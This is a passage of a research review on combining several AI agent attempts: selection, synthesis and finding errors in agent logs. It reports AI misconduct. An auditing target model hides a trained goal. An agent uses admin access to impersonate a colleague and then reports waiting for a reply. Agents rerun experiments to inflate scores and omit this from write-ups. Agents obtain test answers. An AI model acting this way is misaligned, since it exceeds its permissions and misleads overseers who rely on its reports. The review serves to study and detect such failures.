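Open-ended investigations are even harder, because the agent has to decide what to look for. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic tested agents that examine other models for undesirable goals and habits. One test used a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. The investigating agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use tools that analyse its internal activity.

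Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and gave their findings to an outer agent, which combined them in its own investigation. The outer agent found the goal 42% of the time, compared with 13% for a single investigation. Boyer (2025), in reading-group notes on the work, adds that the outer agent started from ten randomly chosen reports and that each run took three to eight hours.

Anthropic attributed many failures of single investigations to agents fixating on an early hypothesis. An agent chooses each step based on its log so far, so a log full of tests of one idea probably makes the agent more likely to test it again. The target model also had many biases that could distract an agent from their cause. Boyer's notes list more than fifty, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, that had a common origin in the training data. An agent that finds the chocolate bias can spend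 hours confirming it without asking where it comes from. Independent investigations are likely to start from different biases, and an agent that reads about several of these biases has a better chance of seeing what they have in common.

A vote among the reports would have done badly, because if each of ten reports has a 13% chance of naming the goal, only 1.3 of them name it on average. The chance that at least one names it is 1 − 0.87^10, or 75%. (The formula for a single task applies because all the investigations had the same target.) The outer agent's 42% is far above the 13% success rate of one investigation, but a perfect selector with ten such reports could have reached 75%.

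These percentages may not carry over to other audits. They come from a single target model with an artificial goal, and Anthropic used the same test while developing the agents, which may have inflated the results.

### Choosing among software patches

A coding agent's log can be as long as a search agent's, but the agent produces a patch, which a selector can examine or run without reading the log. However, *EGSS* (2026), which proposes a method for combining coding attempts, points out that selectors applied only after the patches are finished discard the debugging evidence in the logs.

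Agents don't have access to the benchmark's hidden tests, so they have to write their own. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes a system in which each of eight attempts produces a patch and tests. A program then runs each attempt's tests on the other attempts' patches. An agent that misunderstands the bug will probably write tests that its own patch passes, so tests from other attempts are a more independent check, unless those agents misunderstand the bug in the same way.

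*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) uses LLM judges instead. Critics first examine each patch separately and reject those that look wrong. A judge then compares every pair of remaining patches several times. A third method, in *SWE-World* (2026), uses a model to predict each patch's test report, so no code has to run.

All three papers report results on SWE-bench Verified with eight attempts per issue:

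| Method | Single attempt | Selected patch | At least one correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests from the attempts (*Kozuchi Agent*) | 67% to 69% | 75.2% | 81.6% |
| Critics and pairwise comparison (Sunkaraneni and colleagues) | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% |
| Predicted test reports (*SWE-World*) | 55.0% | 68.2% | – |

Because the patches came from different models, the table doesn't show which method is best. A fairer measure is how much of the possible gain each one achieved:

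(accuracy of the selected patch − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1).

This is 78% for the critics and comparisons of Sunkaraneni and colleagues, and a little over half for the tests in *Kozuchi Agent*. Those tests added less than they appear to in the table, because ordering the patches by size and taking the first would have solved 362 of the 500 issues. Single attempts solved 334 to 343, and selection with the tests solved 376. *SWE-World* is best compared with two earlier scorers, which reached only 59.4% and 59.6% with the same agent's attempts.

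Gains can be much smaller with fewer attempts. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that a tournament of pairwise comparisons among three attempts added 1.1 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.4 and 1.9 points on two related benchmarks.

In the experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, 89% of the issues that the system failed to solve had no correct patch among the eight, so selection was no longer the main problem. Doubling the number of attempts to sixteen raised the share of issues with at least one correct patch only from 79.0% to 79.2%. Comparing each pair of patches three times instead of once raised the share of issues solved only from 75.5% to 76.2%, and the cost per issue rose from $0.97 to $1.10.

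Giving the judge more information helped more than asking it again. Sunkaraneni and colleagues used a fixed set of patches by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, and varied only whether the judge had access to the surrounding code. Access raised the rate at which the judge preferred the correct patch from 54% to 59% in pairs with one correct and one incorrect patch, counting ties as half. The share of issues solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, although each judgment took considerably longer. At least one patch was correct on 79.2% of the issues, so the judge missed most of the possible gain even with access to the code.

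## Is it better to choose one attempt or to write a new answer?

A new answer written from several attempts can be better than any of them, whereas choosing one limits the result to the best attempt. But the new answer may also repeat errors from the weaker attempts. Lee and colleagues found that writing a new answer worked clearly better than choosing one for long research reports, but made less difference for search questions. Results from other experiments conflict, even on similar tasks.

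### An experiment that favoured selection

Maryanskyy (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, compared ways of combining attempts on 42 tasks, which ranged from debugging and logic puzzles to policy analysis and poetry. In the main tests, Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each made one attempt. One of three rules then produced the final answer:

- Selection: a panel of Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and a DeepSeek model compared the attempts in pairs, and a program returned the winner.
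- Voting: each of the three agents named the attempt it considered best, so this was not an ordinary majority vote.
- Synthesis: Claude Sonnet read the three attempts and wrote a new answer.

The panel compared each final answer with the best output from a run that used only Opus. Ties counted as half a win, so a win rate of 0.5 means the two were equally good. Two other models that had taken no part in the selection then repeated the grading.

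| Attempts by | Rule | Win rate, original panel | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selection | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Voting | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Synthesis | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Opus, three times | Selection | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Selection | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The independent judges' scores are more reliable, because the original panel graded attempts that it had chosen itself, and a judge that rated an attempt highly once will probably do so again. With independent judges, selection lost about two thirds of its lead over the baseline, while synthesis still did much worse than the baseline. The evidence against synthesis is therefore stronger than the evidence for selection.

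But the comparison was uneven. Sonnet, normally a smaller model than Opus, wrote every synthesis, while selection returned text by one of the three agents. Maryanskyy didn't test Opus as the writer or measure how well Sonnet does the tasks alone, so the low score may partly reflect Sonnet's own ability. Sonnet was also on the panel, but it gave its own syntheses a win rate of only 0.23, so bias towards its own writing is not a concern.

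### How good a selector has to be

Maryanskyy also derives how good a selector must be before a mixed team beats its best member. Let M be the average quality of the team's attempts and O the expected quality of the best one. The selector's quality is

s = (average quality of the selected attempt − M)/(O − M),

which is 0 for a random choice and 1 for a selector that always finds the best attempt. When answers are simply right or wrong, s is the same as the share of the possible gain, the measure applied above to the patch selectors.

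The selected attempt has an average quality of M + s(O − M). If the best model alone averages B, the team does better when

s > (B − M)/(O − M).

Suppose the best model averages 0.70, the team averages 0.62 because its other members are weaker, and the best of the team's attempts averages 0.80. The threshold is then (0.70 − 0.62)/(0.80 − 0.62), or 0.44. If the selector falls below that, using the best model alone is better.

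A judge's accuracy can change with the number of attempts. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges of research agents and found that they were less accurate at picking the one sound attempt when it was among four to seven flawed ones than when it was paired with a single flawed one.

The threshold also assumes that repeated runs of one model are all about equally good. This is clearly false for tasks with checkable answers. DeepSWE-preview, for example, solved far more software issues with the best of five attempts than with one. The assumption is also doubtful for open-ended tasks. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), an LLM judge chose among responses by the same model, and a different model graded the chosen response. Selection raised the score by 7.8 points with four responses and by 17.2 with forty.

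Maryanskyy's evidence for the assumption is that the three Opus attempts had a win rate of about 0.5. But the baseline was already the best output of an Opus-only run, so we would expect a rate near 0.5 even if selection helps. The independent judges called all 756 comparisons for this team a tie. That would be very surprising for separately written stories and poems, so the judges may often have been comparing a text with itself.

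A fairer threshold compares the mixed team with the same number of attempts by the best model. Let H be the expected quality of the best of those. If the selector is equally good with both sets, the mixed team wins when

s > (B − M)/((B − M) + (O − H)).

If H is 0.77 in the example, the threshold rises from 0.44 to 0.73. If H is 0.80 or more, the mixed team never wins, however good the selector is.

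The judges also disagreed about whether mixing models helped. The DeepSeek model, the only judge on the original panel unrelated to any of the agents, gave the mixed team a win rate of 0.60 and the Opus team 0.62.

### Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA

The debate about mixing began with methods that write new answers. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranged six open models in layers. Each model in the first layer answers the prompt. Each model in the next layer reads all of those answers and uses them to write a new one, and after the last layer a single model writes the final answer. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge based on GPT-4 compares responses with GPT-4's own, the system had a win rate of 65.1% and GPT-4o had 57.5%.

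The Mixture-of-Agents study also tested having the final model choose one of the answers instead of writing its own, and this did clearly worse. Maryanskyy overlooks this test and states that the study never varied the method of aggregation. The test gave the opposite result to Maryanskyy's, although both used open-ended prompts and an LLM judge.

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Self-MoA, which merges six attempts by the best of the six models, WizardLM-2-8x22B, instead of attempts by all six. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for a two-layer mixture of all six models and 53.1% for WizardLM alone. Mixing models makes the attempts more varied but brings in weaker ones, and in their experiments the merged answer depended more on the quality of the attempts than on their variety.

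The earlier study found that mixing helped, with six different models scoring 61.3% and six attempts by one model scoring 56.7%. The difference is probably due to the choice of that one model, since the same study reports 63.8% when the attempts came from WizardLM, which is higher than the mixture's score.

Qwen1.5-110B wrote the combined answers in both studies. Its win rate on its own was only 43.9%, but the answers it wrote from WizardLM's attempts were better than WizardLM's. Synthesis can therefore succeed even when the writer is weaker than the model that made the attempts, which is evidence against blaming Maryanskyy's result on Sonnet alone.

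### Merging a model's own attempts

The most direct comparison gives one model the same attempts and has it either choose or write. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, did this with a method called *Generative Self-Aggregation*. A model makes three attempts, and the next prompt presents them as reference material and asks for a new solution. It doesn't ask the model to rate the attempts or find their errors. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

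| | MATH | GPQA | MBPP (short programs) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt at temperature 0 | 76.5% | 41.1% | 73.2% | 48.0% |
| Model chooses one of three attempts | 76.8% | 38.4% | 72.6% | 50.2% |
| Model writes a new answer from three | 78.3% | 42.2% | 74.2% | 55.9% |
| Majority vote over four attempts | 77.3% | 40.4% | – | – |
| Best attempt in hindsight | 86.7% | 56.5% | 78.6% | 61.7% |

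Writing a new answer beat choosing one attempt on all four benchmarks, by the widest margin on AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts. With Llama 3 8B, writing a new answer also scored higher on all four, but by at most two points.

In the Llama results on GPQA and MBPP, writing a new answer had its largest advantage over choosing an attempt when only one of the three attempts was correct. It occasionally succeeded even when all three were wrong. Some of those successes on GPQA may be lucky guesses, since the questions have only four options, but a working program on MBPP is less likely to be luck.

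Li, Feng and colleagues suggest that ordinary training teaches models to write answers but not to judge them. If so, training a model to select should close the gap. Toshniwal and colleagues, who trained the GenSelect selectors, argue that selection can work as well as synthesis and is easier to train. A program can label all the attempts as right or wrong before training starts, but it has to check newly written answers during training.

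Their selector can be roughly compared with AggLM, the aggregator trained by Zhao and colleagues, because both started from Qwen3-1.7B and read eight attempts by that model. The selector achieved 80% of the possible gain on AIME 2024, 74% on AIME 2025 and 40% on HMMT 2025, while AggLM achieved 77%, 56% and 43%. The attempts and the training differed, but on mathematics these figures give no reason to prefer writing a new answer to choosing an attempt.

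### Merging in rounds

A model's prompt has room for only a few long attempts. *Recursive Self-Aggregation*, a method from Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, gets around this by merging small groups repeatedly:

1. A model makes 16 attempts.
2. A program draws four of them at random, and the model reads these and writes an improved solution. This happens 16 times with different draws, which gives 16 new solutions.
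3. The new solutions replace the old ones, and step 2 repeats for ten rounds.
4. The program returns one of the last 16 solutions at random. It could also take a vote among them.

In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the sum of the divisors of 9! (362,880) that end in 1. All four attempts in the prompt included the fact that a multiple of 5 can't end in 1, but only one included the fact that an even number can't either. The new solution used both facts, which left ten divisors to check. It listed them in a table, which none of the attempts had done, and added 1, 21 and 81 to get 103.

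The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model:

| | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% |
| Random choice among attempts the model judged correct, out of 160 | 48.2% | 32.8% | 50.9% |
| One attempt, revised ten times | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% |
| Majority vote over 160 attempts | 68.3% | 35.0% | – |
| One merge of four attempts | 56.5% | 36.2% | 51.9% |
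| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% |

Most of the gain came from repeating the merge. A single merge did worse than the vote on AIME, although the vote used far more attempts. The full method beat the vote by about five points on AIME and by over twelve on HMMT. It generated roughly as many solutions as the vote but used more computation, because the model also had to read four solutions for each new one it wrote. On SuperGPQA, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the vote was slightly ahead, at 48.2% to 47.4%.

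The method can also help much stronger models. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, from 37.8% to 59.3%. The model's full reasoning was hidden, so each merge used summaries.

The improvement seems to come mainly from spreading correct solutions rather than discovering new ones. On the mathematics problems, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the 16 stayed about the same from round to round, while the average accuracy of the 16 rose towards that share. On the programming problems, the share fell by 6 to 8%, so merging sometimes lost the only correct program. Synthesis can exceed pass@k in principle, but Venkatraman and colleagues found that the pass@k of the 16 solutions was an upper limit in practice. More initial attempts raise this limit, but good solutions then need more rounds to spread.

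Training a model to solve problems can make it worse at merging attempts. With Recursive Self-Aggregation, the small Qwen model did worse on four of five benchmarks after ordinary reinforcement learning than before it. Venkatraman and colleagues then trained another copy on an equal mix of plain problems and problems with four attempts attached. This copy beat the conventionally trained one on all five benchmarks, and clearly beat the original model on all but AIME 2025. It improved on LiveCodeBench although the training included no programming problems.

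### Why the results conflict

One possible explanation is the type of answer. *Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, D'souza and colleagues, 2025) compared synthesis with best-of-5 selection by a strong reward model. Command A, a Cohere model, merged five of its own attempts at open-ended prompts in eleven languages. GPT-4o rated the merged answer better in 48% to 55% of cases, depending on the language, and the selected attempt better in 38% to 44%. On grade-school mathematics, selection scored 0.4 to 2.8 points higher than synthesis in six of seven languages. This fits the pattern that Lee and colleagues found.

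But this doesn't explain Maryanskyy's result, since many of those 42 tasks called for long answers and selection beat synthesis on every one.

How the answers are judged might matter more. LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, and a merged answer can easily be longer. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that their system's responses were a little less concise than a single model's. AlpacaEval corrects for length, but the Command A experiment, which used GPT-4o's preferences, may not have. Translations can be checked without an LLM judge, because a specialised metric can score each one against a reference. By that metric, Command A's merged translations beat the reward model's choices, and in German, Russian and Chinese they also beat the best of the five attempts. Lenient judging therefore doesn't explain all of synthesis's success.

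Merging also needs attempts with different strengths. When Khairi and colleagues merged responses from five different models, the result had a win rate of 65.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 61.0% for the best-scoring response. With five responses from DeepSeek-V3 alone, the win rate was 59.0% for the merged response and 58.9% for the best-scoring one. By this standard, Maryanskyy's mixed team should have been well suited to merging.

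The aggregator's strength also had a large effect. Khairi and colleagues found that merging attempts with a 4-billion-parameter model gave worse results than having the same model score them, but merging was better with the 111-billion-parameter Command A. Sonnet is presumably far more capable than either model, so size alone can't explain its poor results.

None of these differences fully explains the conflict. Maryanskyy's experiment used a single writer and compared its answers with a demanding baseline, the best output of an Opus-only run. Its result for synthesis is an outlier among these studies, but it also used newer models than the others that compared choosing with writing. When the attempts are already complete and well organised, a writer may have little to add and could easily make them worse. Testing this would require the same strong model to do both tasks, choosing from a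 set of attempts and writing a new answer from the same set.

Some systems do both. *LLM-Blender* (2023) ranks the responses and then merges only the top few, which keeps the worst ones out of the result. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a system for biomedical questions in which an LLM judge scores the candidate answers and either returns the best or combines several. The judge worked especially well on questions with exact answers, such as yes or no, a name or a list. The paper predicts that merging will be most useful for longer answers, where different models may emphasise different parts of the evidence.

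## Why does an aggregator miss errors hidden in the logs?

An aggregator can avoid or repair a wrong attempt only if it detects the mistake. An agent can carry on after a mistake and deliver a wrong result many steps later, as Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), whereas an ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. The agent used its administrator access to the company's chat system to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who read only those 81 turns would probably blame a colleague for not replying.

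### The error that decides the outcome

Many mistakes in a log do no harm. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the *decisive error* as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a successful one.

Suppose an agent needs a company's revenue for 2023. It misspells the company's name at step 4 and corrects it at step 5. At step 12 it opens the annual report for 2022, and at step 40 it converts that report's figure into euros. Step 12 is the decisive error. Correcting step 4 would not change the answer, and the conversion at step 40 is done correctly but uses the wrong year's figure.

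Detecting that a run failed, locating the step that caused the failure and explaining the mistake are separate tasks. An aggregator that only chooses among attempts needs to do just the first. An aggregator must also locate the mistake to reuse the sound part of a failed attempt, and explain the mistake to repair the rest.

Even telling failed runs from successful ones can be hard. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested statistical methods that use a log's length and structure but not its text. On coding tasks, one of the best methods ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one about 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the signal came from failed runs being shorter. On tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, no method got above 67%.

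### Rare errors and false alarms

Suppose one step in a 300-step log is bad, and a reader catches bad steps 80% of the time but wrongly flags 2% of good ones. On average, the reader will raise about six false alarms (299 × 0.02) and 0.8 correct flags per log, so only about 12% of its flags will be right.

The number of flags doesn't separate flawed logs from sound ones either. Flawed logs get 6.8 flags on average and sound ones get 6.0, and only about 0.2% of sound logs get none. In a ten-step log, 82% of the same reader's flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct in the long log, the reader would have to reduce its false alarms from 2% of good steps to less than 0.3%.

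An aggregator that rejected every attempt with a correctly flagged error would also discard many good attempts, because agents often correct their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that used websites and desktop programs. The agents later corrected 725 of them (52%) without outside help.

### How often models find the step

*Who&When* is a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on questions that require research. People labeled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step. A program assembled the teams for 126 short runs, and people designed the team for the other 58, which are longer. Zhang and colleagues report that early tests with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 gave accuracies below 10%.

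Newer results are much better. The table combines figures from Zhao and colleagues with those from *ReCast* (2026), which tested three models that went through the logs one step at a time.

| | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 10 steps | 32.5 steps |
| Random guess | 12% | – |
| Best method without a language model | 21% | – |
| Three models, one step at a time (*ReCast*) | 30% to 32% | 17% to 21% |
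| GPT-5.5, whole log at once | 45% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 45% to 50% | – |

Strong recent models still miss the decisive step in about half of the runs, although a typical run has only ten steps. In Zhao and colleagues' main test, the models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some evidence from them. The logs an aggregator has to read can be many times longer.

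Some of this accuracy may come from shortcuts rather than from checking the log. If the labelled step is usually near the end, a rule that always names the last step scores well without reading anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore proposes comparing every method with rules that always name the first, middle or last step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that, on each benchmark it examined, a method that never checked one step against another could match or beat GPT-4.1. GPT-5.5 beat the best method that uses no language model, which suggests that it does more than guess from position, but it could still be relying on suspicious wording.

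The labels also have problems. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 long runs ended when a content filter blocked a call by the *orchestrator*, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the label attributes the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator, so a model that named the blocked call as the cause would lose points.

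*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) asks models to find every error in a log, not only the decisive one. Four annotators with debugging experience marked 841 errors in 148 logs and sorted them into categories, such as invented tool results and needlessly repeated tool calls. A model has to name both the right place and the right category. The best model in the original tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Errors were common, with at least one in 575 of the 1,987 recorded operations, so rarity can't explain the low score. More likely causes are the length of the logs, some of which exceeded the models' input limits, and the number of categories.

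Later papers compute scores on TRAIL differently, so the scores should be compared with care. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) measures the share of the marked errors that a method finds. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) measures the share of a method's reported errors that match a marked one. A method that reported only one obvious error per log could score very well on the second measure and badly on the first.

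Errors in coding logs are also hard to find. In *CodeTracer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, found about 16% of the wrong steps, and about 17% of the steps it flagged were wrong. On the hardest logs, both figures were around 13%.

A model may also fail to use information that it has already extracted from a log. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) trained a simple classifier to find the failing step from a model's internal activity. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier was right 48% of the time on one set of logs, compared with 14% for the model's own answers with the best prompt. The gap may overstate how much information the model extracted, because a classifier trained on labelled logs can also learn where mistakes usually occur in that benchmark.

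### AgenTracer: finding the error by rerunning the log

Human labels take a lot of work and are open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues' system, AgenTracer, produces labels automatically from both failed and successful runs.

For a failed run, it works as follows:

1. A model that has seen the correct solution proposes a small correction to the first step, without giving the solution away.
2. The agents continue from the corrected step to the end.
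3. If the run still fails, the model goes back to the original log and corrects the second step instead, and so on. The first correction that leads to success marks the decisive error.

A program takes a successful run, damages a random step and has the agents redo everything after it. If the run now fails, the program labels the damaged step as the cause.

Zhang and colleagues collected over 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems in this way and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model. On Who&When, the model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18%.

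These labels can be wrong by chance, because an agent may act differently on each rerun. Suppose the true mistake is at step 6, and a rerun from any earlier step has a 20% chance of succeeding by luck. The search then stops too early 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). Repeating the reruns would show which corrections help reliably, but the published procedure does only one rerun per step.

Artificial faults can also be easier to find than real ones. Zhao and colleagues planted faults in coding logs and found that a trivial check could detect one type perfectly, because the edit had left a mark. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark with 12,326 failed runs, introduces each fault after exactly replaying the beginning of a successful run, so everything before the fault is known to be sound. It notes that failures become subtler as agents improve, so older collections of faults could be a poor guide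 to the mistakes of current agents.

### Evidence that nobody used

For each of 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When, Wang and colleagues identified the earliest mistake whose consequences reached the final failure. This differs slightly from the decisive error, because correcting the earliest mistake would not necessarily have saved the run.

In the Who&When runs, the original mistake came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure followed a median of 67% of the run later. Of these mistakes, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and another 26% were invented facts or results.

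In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7. In 41, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one such case, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%), but no response fully corrected the mistake. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but still relied on the same false assumption, so they soon got stuck again.

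The lack of successful repairs is weak evidence that agents rarely correct themselves, because all 95 runs had failed and the sample leaves out runs that succeeded because an agent corrected itself in time. Duan and colleagues' results suggest that such corrections are common. The finding about unused evidence matters more for an aggregator, because it means the log often already contains the evidence needed to reject a bad attempt.

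Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude, for the annotation and did not have a human check its reliability. Claude chose a step within one step of the human label in 59% of the Who&When runs. It chose an earlier step than the human label in 37 of the 88 runs, often because the plan already contained a false assumption that the labelled step acted on.

An aggregator can misread or ignore evidence in the same way, as AggAgent did in most of the failures that Lee and colleagues examined.

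### How errors stay out of sight

An aggregator can miss errors in the logs when a confident final report hides them. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, warn that a research agent's finished paper can conceal made-up data, false citations and basic misunderstandings.

Owen and Bye (2026), researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, saw something similar in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a model. When they made little progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described this in its log as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

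Such reruns can raise the reported score substantially. If a change has no effect on the average score, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. An aggregator that read only the write-up would mistake this difference for an improvement.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on Claude agents that had searched for ways to reduce faults such as deception in other models. After learning that the agents sometimes obtained the test answers or reported only their best results, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 check about 1,600 of their logs for cheating. It found attempts in 39 of them (2.4%). Anthropic thinks the check caught most cases because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

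Access to an agent's reasoning matters more here than AggAgent's results suggest. AggAgent performed almost as well without it, but the reasoning may be the only record of why an agent ran the same experiment ten times.

Summaries hide errors by leaving things out. Pilditch and colleagues analysed a research run of 13 million tokens, 89% of which came from 79 helper agents. The software also compressed the main agent's context eight times. An aggregator that read only the main agent's log would have missed most of the work. Labelling the helpers by their instructions doesn't fully replace reading their logs, because they may have done something else.

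Invented tool results are hard to spot because they often look like real ones. In some of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent gave a tool a placeholder such as "YOUR\_GOOGLE\_MAPS\_API\_KEY" instead of a real value, and the tool reported success. In a log from TRAIL, an agent wrote that it would call a search agent, but its code only printed the request. The plan was reasonable, so a reader would have to compare it with the code to see that no search took place.

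### When selection favours the flawed attempt

Making more attempts can make best-of-k more likely to return one with a hidden flaw. Suppose that 10% of attempts contain a flaw that lifts their score above that of every sound attempt. Best-of-k then returns a flawed attempt whenever there is one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%, with eight attempts and 88% with twenty. Even at the 2.4% rate of attempted cheating that Anthropic found, the probability would be 18% with eight attempts, if cheating always produced the top score.

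An inflated result is worse than a false positive from weak tests, because it scores higher than the correct results, while a faulty program that passes the tests only ties with the correct programs.

A majority vote usually discards such attempts. Even if the flawed 10% all gave the same answer and the sound attempts all gave the correct one, the flawed answer would win a vote among eight only about 0.3% of the time, with ties broken at random. The vote fails when most attempts share the flaw. If a misleading web page leads 60% of them to the same wrong answer, that answer wins 71% of the time. Ordinary voting also doesn't work for research reports, where overstated results are a particular danger.

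Screening the attempts before selection can help a lot, even with a fairly unreliable reader. Suppose the reader rejects 80% of flawed attempts and 20% of sound ones. Only 2% of all attempts are then both flawed and available for selection, so best-of-8 returns a flawed one about 15% of the time instead of 57%. Nearly six sound attempts remain on average, so wrongly rejecting some does little harm. The reader only has to judge each attempt as a whole, not find the decisive step. But the calculation assumes that the reader misses flaws independently in each attempt. If it always misses one kind of flaw, screening won't remove that kind, however many attempts there are.

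### What helps

An aggregator can narrow its search for errors to a few steps by comparing attempts where they diverge. AgentAuditor beat a majority vote this way on questions that required little more than reasoning. Long agent logs are harder to match step by step, because the attempts soon follow different strategies and most steps in one log have no counterpart in another. It may be easier to compare what the attempts claim, such as a date or a test result, and trace each claim to its source. Comparing attempts will not reveal a mistake that they all share.

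Checking claims against tool outputs also works for a single log. In the 300-step example, suppose a second check of each flagged step has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's. A step flagged by both checks is then bad 84% of the time, compared with 12% for a step flagged by the first check alone, but only 64% of bad steps are flagged by both. Comparing the step with a tool output or looking up the fact again should be more independent of the first check than having the same model reread the step.

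The measured gains from this are modest so far, such as AggAgent's small lead on questions with short answers. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the problem in 74% of their failed runs, and that checking beliefs against the environment could have caught it in 43%. These figures are the annotating model's opinion, and nobody reran the agents with the checks added. *Transect* links each label that a model gives to part of a log back to the original text, which makes the labels easier for a person to check.

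Rerunning steps gives the most direct evidence about what caused a failure, but it takes a lot of computation. An average rerun covers half the log, so testing every step of a 300-step log takes about as much computation as 150 new attempts. The aggregator also needs a way to tell whether a rerun succeeded, which it usually lacks. A practical system would rerun only a few suspicious steps. Going back to an earlier step doesn't always help, either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it.

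The larger measured gains come from models trained to diagnose errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave existing multi-agent systems the diagnoses from one such model, AgenTracer, performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a detector that warns the agent before it carries out a doubtful action. The detector learns from earlier logs which sequences of actions tend to be mistakes. Its warnings raised the share of tasks completed by an average of 14.69% across four sets of tasks, including simulated household chores and travel planning.

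Experience with the same kind of task seems to make models much better at identifying errors. On the household chores, three older language models correctly identified the type of error, or that there was none, in only 16–34% of steps when they had no examples. When they could see similar steps from labelled logs, their accuracy rose to 50–64%, close to the trained detector's 64–70%. An aggregator normally gets no such examples, only several unlabelled attempts at a task that may be new to it.
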